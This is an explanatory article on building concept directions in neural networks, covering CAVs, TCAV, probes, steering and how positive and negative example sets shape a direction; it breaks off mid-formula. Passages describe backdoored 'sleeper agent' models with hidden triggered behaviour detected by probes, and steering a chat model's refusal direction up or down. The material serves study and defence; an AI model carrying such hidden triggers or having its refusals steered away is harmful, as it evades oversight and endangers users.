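# How positive and matched negative examples define a concept direction in a neural network

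## How a named concept becomes a direction in activation space

A concept direction is a vector that stands for one named concept, such as "striped" or "deceptive", in a trained neural network. To find it, researchers collect inputs that have the concept (the positive set) and inputs to compare them with (the negative set). They run both sets through the network and compute a direction that separates the positive set's activations (the network's internal numbers for each input) from the negative set's.

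The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent and how they compute their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but not what its internal numbers come to mean, and those numbers have no labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described the problem as translating between two vector spaces, one built from the network's own values and one from the concepts people think in. They introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and a test based on it, TCAV, and much of the later work uses the same method.

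### Activations

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The new list, treated as a vector, is the layer's activation for that input. If a layer has *m* neurons, each input becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space. An image network often arranges a layer's output as a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels, which the researcher flattens into one long vector.

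In a language model, the researcher has to choose a position in the text as well as a layer, because a transformer, the usual architecture, computes an activation at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most researchers use either the activation at the last token, which draws on all the text before it, or the average activation over the tokens of a response. They usually take these activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each component of the network adds its output.

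Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A direction avoids this problem by taking a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer.

### The assumption behind the word "direction"

Anyone who refers to "the striped direction" assumes that the network represents stripes along one straight line in activation space. Interpretability researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, projecting an activation onto the line measures how much of the concept is present, and moving the activation along the line changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

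Much of the idea's appeal comes from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so about the same vector separates the male word from the female word in both pairs. This pattern is less general than the famous example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

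The hypothesis remains an assumption. Its strong form, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, looks false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. Many cases support the weak form, that some concepts have linear directions, but it is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for concepts that don't. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

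How accurately a linear classifier can read a concept from a network's activations depends on how the concept is defined. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the network already represented the stones linearly in those terms.

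Even high accuracy doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. A flat boundary may separate two groups of activations even if there is no consistent direction that one could use to manipulate the concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly. The recipe below returns a vector whether or not the network represents the concept linearly.

### The recipe, with "striped"

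Suppose an analyst wants to know how an image classifier represents stripes. The classifier has a label for zebras but none for stripes. The analyst can still define the concept with example images of stripes, because the examples need not come from the network's training data or match its labels.

1. The analyst gathers a positive set, say photographs of striped objects. Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from 30 pictures found with a search engine.
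2. She gathers a negative set, in the basic version simply random photographs.
3. She runs every picture through the network and records the activation at one chosen layer.
4. She trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, **v** · **a** + *b*, and answers "striped" when the result is above zero.
5. She keeps the weights **v** and discards the constant. The inputs for which the sum equals zero form a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the groups, and **v** is its normal, the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. This is the CAV.

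The classifier in step 4 is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label. Researchers usually check that the procedure worked by measuring the probe's accuracy on pictures held out from training. This accuracy also helps them choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well throughout the network, while probes for objects and people improved in the later layers. In language models, the best layer is often near the middle. In one study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, the best results came from layer 15 of 28.

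A probe with high accuracy can decode the concept from the activations, but it cannot show whether the network uses that information.

A simpler alternative does without a classifier. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}$$

This is the difference of means. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and its average activations are (5, 4) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.8, 0.6).

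The negative examples may show the opposite of the concept (negative sentiment against positive) or only its absence (neutral text against positive). *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) treats these as two different comparisons. When the examples come in matched pairs, the difference of means equals the average difference within the pairs. A probe and a difference of means fitted on the same data generally point in different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the probe as finding where the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means as finding how the activations move when the concept changes.

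### Scoring inputs

The most direct use of a direction is to score new inputs. The researcher projects an input's activation onto the direction, and a higher score should mean the concept is more strongly present. In the two-neuron example, a picture with activation (5, 1) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, while the average random picture scores 1.4.

Kim and colleagues sorted images by a similar score, the cosine of the angle between an image's activation and the CAV. When they sorted images of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes. Sorting images of neckties by a "model women" direction brought up three pictures of women wearing neckties. They presented these results as a way to check that a CAV matches its concept and to expose biases in the example images. Both uses seem reasonable. Pinstripes plausibly ranked highest because the CEOs in the positive set wore suits.

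Researchers use the same kind of score to detect harmful behaviour in language models. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off hidden harmful behaviour. They built one detector from the difference between mean activations on positive and negative examples. Each example asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in the positives and "no" in the negatives. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in these examples, yet the detector reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a prompt with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without. The researchers attributed this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The result therefore supports using this direction as a detector,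 but it is rather weak evidence that the direction represents "danger".

### Measuring a prediction's sensitivity

Scoring treats the network as something to read from. TCAV asks whether the concept affects what the network predicts. Take the part of the network after the chosen layer as a function *h*, which turns an activation into a score for one class, such as "zebra". Nudge a picture's activation **a** slightly along the unit CAV **v** and see how fast the zebra score changes:

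$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(\mathbf{a} + \epsilon \mathbf{v}) - h(\mathbf{a})}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(\mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

This is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇*h* lists how strongly the zebra score responds to each neuron, and its dot product with **v** adds up those responses, each weighted by the matching component of the concept direction. If the gradient for a picture were (0.5, −0.2) and the concept direction were (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. Because this is positive, a small push along the direction would raise the zebra score.

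The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), a score near 1 means the concept shifts predictions towards the class, a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, and a low score means it shifts predictions away from the class. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a slightly positive sensitivity counts as much as a strongly positive one.

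Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image networks and found that "red" was important for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, as one would hope. They also found undesirable associations, such as "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron". Many of these tests used other named concepts as negatives instead of random pictures. They also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the mildest, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. Consistent with this, the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

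For a stricter check, they built a case in which they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, replacing correct captions with random words at varying rates. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed this approximate ground truth. Fifty crowd workers judging from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction, picked the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The result is good for TCAV, but the case was favourable because they could get examples of the caption alone by shuffling every pixel outside it, which nobody can do with deception.

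### Steering

The third use changes the network's output. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to an activation while the network is running:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α moves the activation away from the concept. With α = 2, the example direction moves an activation of (1, 1) to (2.6, 2.2). The later layers then process the altered activation without any retraining.

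Refusal is a much-studied case. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on prompts that a chat model refuses, subtracted the average on prompts that it answers, and used the resulting vector to increase or decrease refusal. The behaviour changed when they changed the activation, which is evidence that a probe cannot give. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into this evidence. An added vector can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route, and a direction found on one kind of text may not work on another.

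### Starting from features instead

Other methods start from the activations rather than from a named concept, and researchers name what they find afterward. The best-known tool of this kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions without labels, such that a few of them at a time add up to roughly the original activation. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction most and decide what to call it. Templeton and colleagues identified the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, this way. For images, *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method by Ghorbani and colleagues that cuts the pictures of one class into segments and clusters them. A person then has to inspect each cluster to say what it shows.

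Discovery methods can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, including some that have no name. A name-first method finds directions only for concepts that someone has chosen in advance. But a doctor who wants to know about aneurysms can use it by collecting pictures of them, whereas a learned dictionary may have no entry for aneurysms, or several. Learning a dictionary also doesn't guarantee better directions. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), there is growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear baselines.

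### Where the name comes from

A drawback of starting from a name is that the name plays no part in the computation. The analyst labels the folder of positive pictures "striped", but she computes the direction only from the two sets of activations. The difference of means would be identical if she had labeled the same folder "zebra" or "savannah".

Suppose the first neuron in the two-neuron layer responds to stripes and the second to grass. The positives averaged (5, 4) because the analyst had collected mostly pictures of zebras on grass, so the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives grass substantial weight. A striped shirt against a white wall, with activation (5, 1), scores 4.6, and an empty lawn, with activation (1, 6), scores nearly as high at 4.4. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this if the held-out pictures came from the same folders.

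Such differences are harder to notice in real data. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair of short programs of the kind used to find a direction for "correct code". Both should add up the odd values at even positions in a list, but the faulty one steps through the odd positions instead. The faulty program also uses a loop where the correct one uses a single compact expression, names its variables differently, and tests for odd numbers in another way. A difference of means keeps every property that differs systematically between the two sets of examples. If the correct programs in a collection tend to be the compact ones, compactness becomes part of the direction labelled "correct".

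## Positive examples from annotators, rules and generated data

The computation never uses the concept's name, so the positive examples have to define the concept. Someone must decide which pictures count as striped, which chess positions are dangerous for the king, and which sentences express urgency. Often people label the examples themselves. A formula can also assign the labels, for instance by measuring how red each image is. Increasingly, researchers use a language model or a graphics program to generate examples of a chosen concept, so the label exists before the example does.

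All of these methods produce some wrong labels. The harm depends on the number of errors, but even more on whether they follow a pattern.

### What wrong labels do to a direction

Suppose a fraction *a* of the labelled positives lack the concept and a fraction *b* of the labelled negatives have it. If the errors are random, so that each mislabelled example is typical of the group it really belongs to, the difference of means becomes

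$$\left[(1-a)\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} + a\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}\right] - \left[(1-b)\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-} + b\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+}\right] = (1-a-b)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-})$$

If 10% of the examples in each set are mislabeled, the difference of (4, 3) from the two-neuron example shrinks to (3.2, 2.4) but points the same way. Random errors therefore mostly make a direction harder to distinguish from sampling noise, and more examples can make up for that.

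Systematic annotation errors change the concept direction. In that layer, the first neuron responds to stripes and the second to grass. Suppose 60% of the striped pictures show zebras on grass, with activation (5, 6), and 40% show striped shirts indoors, with activation (5, 1), which gives the average of (5, 4). An annotator who thinks of stripes as an animal marking leaves out the shirts. Every picture in the positive set is still striped, but the set's average rises to (5, 6). Its difference from the random pictures' average of (1, 1) changes from (4, 3) to (4, 5), so the "striped" direction gives more weight to grass than to stripes.

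### Labels from people

An analyst usually starts by picking examples for a new concept herself, as Kim and colleagues did when they used 30 search-engine pictures for some concepts. Someone can collect 30 pictures in an afternoon and look at each one, so outright mislabelling should be rare. But the pictures may not cover the whole concept. If the search engine's top results for "striped" are mostly fabric, the positive set defines striped fabric rather than stripes in general.

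For larger sets, researchers use collections that are already labelled. The most widely used is Broden, which Bau and colleagues built in 2017 to find out which concepts individual neurons respond to. It combines four image datasets (ADE20k, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset) with labels for more than 1,190 concepts in total, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures.

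Broden combines datasets that were labelled in quite different ways. In ADE20k, one expert annotator outlined and named nearly everything, which made the names more uniform than a crowd's would be. Zhou and colleagues, who built ADE20k, had her label 61 of the images again six months later, and on average 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The other pixels differed because she drew an object's edge differently, gave the object another name, or labelled more or less of the scene. The figure measures one trained person's consistency, and two people would presumably agree less.

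Medical concepts need experts to label the examples. Derm7pt, a dataset that Kawahara and colleagues published in 2019, has 1,011 cases of skin lesions, with labels for the seven signs on a checklist that dermatologists use to spot melanoma. Three major signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, count two points each, and four minor signs, such as irregular streaks, count one each. A lesion that scores three or more is suspicious. The cases and labels come from a teaching atlas compiled by specialists, and researchers have used the labels to fit concept directions in melanoma classifiers. Even expert labels contain some error, because a dermatologist has to judge whether a streak is irregular, and two dermatologists may judge the same lesion differently.

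Untrained viewers can miss many of the concepts that a dataset's annotators labelled. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants in the relevant groups each saw ten images and marked which concepts on a list were present. On average, they found 71.7% of the labelled concepts when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, although the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Results varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 25 to 28 percentage points.

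The missed concepts probably reflect both carelessness and real disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two. The results do suggest that crowd annotators should be asked about a few concepts at a time. They also suggest that many labels in these datasets mark things an ordinary viewer doesn't notice, like a small object in a corner. A direction fitted on such pictures has to detect the object in activations that mostly reflect the rest of the scene.

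Accurately labelled images may still be the wrong kind for training a probe. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) first tried concepts from Broden on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. Probes trained on Broden's images did not generalise well to arbitrary ImageNet images, so the researchers built their own concept sets.

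### One network, two labelled datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much the choice of dataset affects an explanation. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). They split each dataset into 60% for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The network and methods were the same both times, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the data.

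Their first method predicts the network's answer from the concept labels of each image, with a penalty that favours short lists of concepts. The prediction "hockey arena" depended on grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but on playthings and roads with Pascal. The concept "dog" helped explain the prediction "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

The second method names single neurons after the concept they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. For example, one was named for pool tables with ADE20k and for horses with Pascal. In most of the 60 cases, the neuron's score for the other dataset's concept fell below the usual threshold, which suggests that the names didn't differ just because the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

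The third test used CAVs. For 32 concepts that both datasets label, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one CAV on each dataset and measured the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular ones. They also checked how well each CAV ranked images with the concept above images without it (AUROC, where 50% is guessing). Five randomly chosen concepts came out as follows:

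| Concept | Cosine between the two CAVs | AUROC, Pascal | AUROC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Averaged over all 32 concepts, the AUROC was 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, but the cosine between a concept's two directions was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a layer of 512 numbers, the width of ResNet-18's last layer before its output, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The two "rock" directions are nearly perpendicular, although each finds rocks fairly well in its own dataset.

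Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. That explanation seems likely, but the negatives change along with the positives, since images without a rock also look different in the two datasets. A linear classifier in a large space can also often separate two groups in many different ways, so two CAVs might disagree somewhat even if they came from the same dataset. One would want to compare CAVs fitted on two halves of ADE20k before attributing the whole gap to the difference between the datasets. The experiment also covers just one network.

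It does establish that a good test score on one dataset doesn't mean the direction holds for the concept in general. The researchers recommend choosing a labelled dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels.

They also found that the labelled concepts were generally harder to recognise than the scenes they were supposed to explain. An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its shower" relies on showers being easier to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers on features from an image network and scored both concepts and scenes with a measure of ranking quality that adjusts for how rare each one is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts used to explain it ranged from toilet at 39.9% to screen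 door at 9.6%.

A low score could mean that the network fails to represent screen doors or that the labelled pictures are a poor sample of them. Either way, the fitted direction doesn't capture the concept well. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise leaving out any concept that is harder to learn than the class it is meant to explain.

### Labels from a rule

A rule applies the same standard to every example, which no annotator does, and it can label a million examples as easily as ten. But its labels reflect whatever the rule measures, which is rarely exactly the concept.

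Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, used a very simple rule to define "red" for RCAV (robust concept activation vectors), their variant of TCAV. They took the 100 images with the highest intensity in the red channel. A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255.

Taken literally, this rule doesn't distinguish red from white. A pure red pixel is (255, 0, 0) and a white one is (255, 255, 255), so both have the maximum red value, and a photograph of a ski slope would score higher than one of a fire engine parked on grey tarmac. Subtracting the average of the other two channels would fix this, since white would then score 0 and pure red 255. The improved rule would still select red things, including many strawberries and fire engines in photographs, rather than redness alone.

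Pfau and colleagues guard against this second problem by balancing classes. Each set in a comparison (red, green, blue and so on) must contain the same number of images from every class. Class then can't be used to distinguish the sets, although things that vary within a class, such as lighting, still could be.

There are usually several reasonable ways to define a concept. For "red", an analyst might use photographs of red objects or plain patches of colour. Pfau and colleagues used colour patches with random noise added for their ImageNet experiments. To choose between such sets, they propose shuffling the labels, which makes the resulting directions meaningless, and measuring how strongly the network appears to depend on each direction. The best set is the one for which these scores vary least, because a real effect then stands out most clearly.

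This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a concept that matters to the network. But it only assesses how noisy the measurement is, so it can't show which of the two sets is closer to what people mean by "red". An analyst studying red cars may be better off with photographs of objects, even if the patches give less noisy statistics.

Konz and colleagues built two concept sets by rule after abandoning Broden. For "snakes", they pooled 17 ImageNet snake classes and added an equal number of random other images, for a total of 4,374 training images. They had no labels for "high-low frequencies", meaning a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, so they ran ImageNet through a different network in which earlier researchers had found neurons for this pattern. They kept the 0.001% of images that activated those neurons most strongly and added an equal number of random images,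 for a total of 362 training images. They needed such a strict cut-off to get images in which the pattern was plainly visible.

Both rules affected the results. The snake probes became steadily more accurate through the network's layers, while the high-low probes were most accurate in the middle. This may partly be because a snake is an object and high-low is a simple visual pattern, but the snake pictures also came from classes that the network had learned to recognise, so later layers would separate them anyway. When the researchers restricted the snake probes to a few neurons, almost all the training images that mattered most or least to them had a honeycomb texture like snake scales. The researchers worried that a high-low probe could succeed by detecting any object boundary, so they ran a separate comparison against ordinary boundaries.

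### Chess concepts from engines and search

Chess is well suited to rules because programmers have spent decades writing formulas for chess concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used such formulas to study AlphaZero, a network that learned the game entirely by playing against itself. They took most of their concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The version they used evaluated a position by adding up handwritten terms for things like material, mobility and king safety.

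Each term is a number, so there was no need to sort positions into positives and negatives. The researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the term's value *c*(*x*) for a position *x* from AlphaZero's activation:

$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) + b \approx c(x)$$

The weights **v** play the same role as in a probe. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player is in check, they used a classifier. They repeated the fit at different layers and stages of training to track where and when each concept became readable. AlphaZero was never given Stockfish's formulas, so a good fit is evidence that it learned something similar on its own.

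But "king safety" in such a study means the score from a formula that Stockfish's programmers wrote. The formula evaluates only the current position, and the engine searches ahead to find out what happens next. The formula therefore counts a queen at full value even when the opponent is about to capture it. If AlphaZero's representation of danger accounts for the coming capture, it will fit the formula worse because it is closer to what a grandmaster means by danger. A poor fit could therefore mean that the network lacks the concept or that it has a better version of it.

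Schut and colleagues took their labels from AlphaZero itself, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers treated positions along the line of play it preferred as positives and positions along inferior lines as negatives. They then looked for a vector with few nonzero entries that gives each positive at least as high a score as its negative:

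$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}_{+} \geq \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}_{-}$$

The aim was to find ideas that human players don't have yet, so nobody had named these concepts beforehand, and there is no outside definition to check the labels against. AlphaZero may choose one line over another for several reasons at once, in which case the vector combines them. Four top grandmasters did better on test positions after studying examples of the concepts. This is some evidence that the examples contained usable chess knowledge, but four players is a small sample, and the result doesn't show that each vector stands for a single idea.

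### Generated images and cut-out concepts

When a program draws the images, their labels are correct by construction. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) used dSprites, a dataset of simple computer-drawn shapes, which records the true value of every concept for every image.

Pfau and colleagues tried to get the same certainty with more realistic pictures. They took Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and gave each garment a texture from an image search, such as spirals or zigzags. For a medical example, they raised the contrast of images of cancerous lymph-node tissue and left healthy tissue alone, which imitates a difference between scanners. Because they controlled the concept exactly, they could change a picture by a known amount and see how the network's output changed. They retextured garments instead of pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds because pasting produces scenes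 that don't occur, like a backpack floating over a bamboo forest, which a network may process in an unusual way. Synthetic positives in general carry this risk, so even when the labels are right, the direction may partly reflect that the pictures are artificial.

A newer approach uses other models to find the concept in real photographs. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) first generates a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a bird. A segmentation model that can outline things it was never specifically trained on then marks where each attribute appears in each image. *ConEx* filters the attributes by whether each appears in a large enough share of the class's images and by how well the outlined regions together cover the object. For each attribute, the outlined regions are the positives, regions for other attributes are the negatives, and the CAV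 is the difference between their means.

Using only the region with the beak keeps the background out of the positive set, unlike using whole photographs. But if the researcher blacks out the rest of the picture, the network responds to the sharp artificial edge, and the concept direction then partly represents that edge. Elisha and colleagues deal with this by masking the activations at every layer and, at the first layer only, filling in the pixels around the border with the average of their unmasked neighbours.

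Neither filter checks whether a region shows the named attribute. If the segmentation model outlines any beak when asked for a yellow one, the "yellow beak" regions could still occur often and lie on the bird, and so pass both filters. Because the labels would be wrong in the same way every time, they would change the concept direction.

### Text from templates and language models

The simplest way to generate examples for a language model is to fill in a template. To study certainty, a researcher might write "I am sure that the shop is open" and "I doubt that the shop is open", then swap in other facts. This gives her hundreds of correctly labelled sentences in minutes. But all the positives contain the word "sure", so a direction fitted on them may track that word and miss confident sentences phrased differently.

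Language models can write far more varied text. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a preprint about how concept directions change from layer to layer, uses text generated this way for 17 concepts, including urgency, sarcasm, deception and "exfiltration", meaning the unauthorised transfer of data. Each concept has about 250 contrast pairs. A pair consists of a paragraph that expresses the concept and another, on the same topic and in the same style, that should not.

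Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the passages, with about twelve contributing to a typical topic. A pair stayed in the collection only if all the contributing models gave it the same label. This filter removes borderline cases that one model would label urgent and another wouldn't, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

In a check of 180 pairs, 31 human raters gave 540 ratings, and 119 pairs (66%) came out clean. Fourteen of the 17 concepts scored 76% or more on Henry's measure of validity, while causation and deception scored about 63%. "Moral valence" did worst, with no clean pairs out of ten. For these three concepts, the models had often written an opposite where the design called for an absence, so the "neutral" passages about morality described bad behaviour. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper from the same project, points out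 that no automatic test of separation can catch this error, because a probe can also separate opposites.

The effect of stock phrasing is harder to assess. Henry acknowledges that, since language models wrote all the text, the directions might reflect how such models tend to *write* an urgent passage. Leaving out one generator at a time made little difference to the results, which is evidence against the quirks of any single model being the cause, but weaker evidence against habits the models share. Refitting the directions on pairs written by people would test this, and Henry describes that test but has not run it.

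A language model can also select existing text. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a model a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its source text. To explain an activation, the model retrieves its nearest neighbours, reads their text, proposes a common theme and averages the activations whose text fits. It can also write negatives that resemble the retrieved text but lack the theme. Using real text for the positives avoids stock phrasing, but the model can only find what is in the database. In a test on summaries of US congressional bills, the database initially contained almost no legal documents, and no nearby activation captured what the bills were about. Adding a small set of legal texts solved the problem.

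For its detection tests, the same study took concepts from a benchmark called AxBench, where each definition is an automatically written description of a sparse autoencoder feature, such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". If the description fits the feature badly, even examples that match it perfectly will miss what the feature responds to.

### The inverted pairs

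Henry's most serious labelling error was simply that about 72% of the exfiltration pairs in the original collection had their labels reversed, with the passage about stealing data marked as the negative. The second version of the preprint, from August 2026, discloses this and uses a corrected set of 249 pairs.

When 72% of pairs are inverted, 72% of each set belongs in the other one. The formula for wrong labels then gives an estimated multiplier of 1 − 0.72 − 0.72 = −0.44 for the difference of means, so the direction is reversed and has less than half its proper length. A monitor built on this direction would give its highest scores to harmless text, and steering towards "exfiltration" would push the model away from exfiltration.

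Such an error could easily go unnoticed in research on the geometry of directions. Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, because the sign of a difference of means depends only on which set the researcher calls positive. Inverting *all* the pairs would therefore not have changed his measurements of how a direction rotates. With 72% inverted, the two sets overlap more than they should, and a probe would reach at most about 72% accuracy on pairs with the same mixture of labels, even if exfiltration were perfectly readable. A researcher could easily mistake that accuracy for a sign that the concept is difficult.

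Reading the examples would have worked much better. If 72% of pairs are inverted, the chance that five randomly chosen pairs all look right is 0.28⁵, or less than 2 in 1,000. Rarer errors take more reading, and at an error rate of 5%, someone has to read about 60 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. That is still only an hour or two of work, so it is surprising that researchers don't report doing it more often.

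### How many positives are enough

There is no established minimum number of positive examples, and researchers mostly report a number that worked. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures, and Pfau and colleagues used 100 to 300 per concept. *Now You See Me (CME)* found that 100 labelled images were enough for simple drawn shapes, while photographs of birds took 15 or more per species. Both CME figures are counts of labelled images, not of positives, and the paper left the effect of sample size to future work.

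Henry measured how well two independent estimates of the same direction agree by splitting the pairs for each concept into halves, computing a difference of means on each half and taking the cosine between the two. The cosine averaged 0.970 across seven language models, so about 125 pairs were enough for a very stable direction in those models.

A rough calculation extends this to other sizes. Each estimate consists of the true difference plus sampling noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the noise in one estimate is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other. If *r* is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true difference, the expected cosine is about

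$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

A cosine of 0.970 gives *r* ≈ 0.031. Since *r* is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, 30 pairs would give *r* ≈ 0.13 and a cosine of about 0.89, and 10 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.72. By this estimate, Kim and colleagues' 30 examples seem reasonable for a first look, at least with a difference of means and a concept that stands out as clearly as Henry's did.

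Other models may need many more pairs. On Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, the same split gave a cosine of 0.760. The formula then gives an *r* of about 0.32, ten times higher, so reaching 0.970 would take roughly 1,300 pairs in each half. A researcher can run this check on her own data in a few minutes, and the result is a better guide than a number from a study of another network.

Agreement between halves only measures how precisely the examples determine a direction. Henry's moral-valence pairs gave a stable direction, even though people checked ten of them and found none clean. In the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, each concept appeared in roughly 300 images or more, yet the CAVs from the two datasets had almost nothing in common. Once the estimate is stable, another 100 pictures from a different source will usually help more than another 1,000 from the same one.

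## Negative examples and what a direction is measured against

A concept direction comes from a comparison, so the negatives shape it as much as the positives do. In the two-neuron layer, where one neuron responds to stripes and the other to grass, the striped pictures averaged (5, 4) and the random pictures (1, 1), which gave the direction (4, 3). If the analyst keeps the same striped pictures but replaces the random ones with empty lawns, which average (1, 6), the direction becomes (4, −2), and grass now counts against "striped" instead of towards it.

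Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, where they looked for a "sporty" direction among car designs. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers (here eight) and rebuilds it from them. They fitted one direction on nine sports cars against random shapes and another on sports cars against nine sedans. Moving a design along the sedan-based direction produced larger sporty cars with a wider base than moving it along the random-based one. With so few examples, some of the difference may be chance. Refitting the sports-against-random direction also changed which cars scored highest on it.

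Researchers mostly use five kinds of negative set. For a direction called "happy" in a language model, they would be:

| Negative set | Example | Question the direction answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Any text from the training data | How does happy text differ from typical text? |
| Examples labelled "absent" | Text that annotators marked as containing no happiness | How does text with happiness differ from text without it? |
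| Positives of other concepts | Angry, proud or frightened text | What distinguishes happiness from these other emotions? |
| The opposite pole | Sad text | Where does a text lie between sad and happy? |
| A generic baseline corpus | Ordinary answers from an assistant | How does this collection differ from the model's everyday output? |

### Random inputs

Random negatives are the default in TCAV. The direction then runs from the average input to the average example of the concept.

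A random set usually contains some examples of the concept, which matters less than one might expect. If a share *p* of all inputs have the concept, and **μ**₀ is the average of those that don't, the difference of means is

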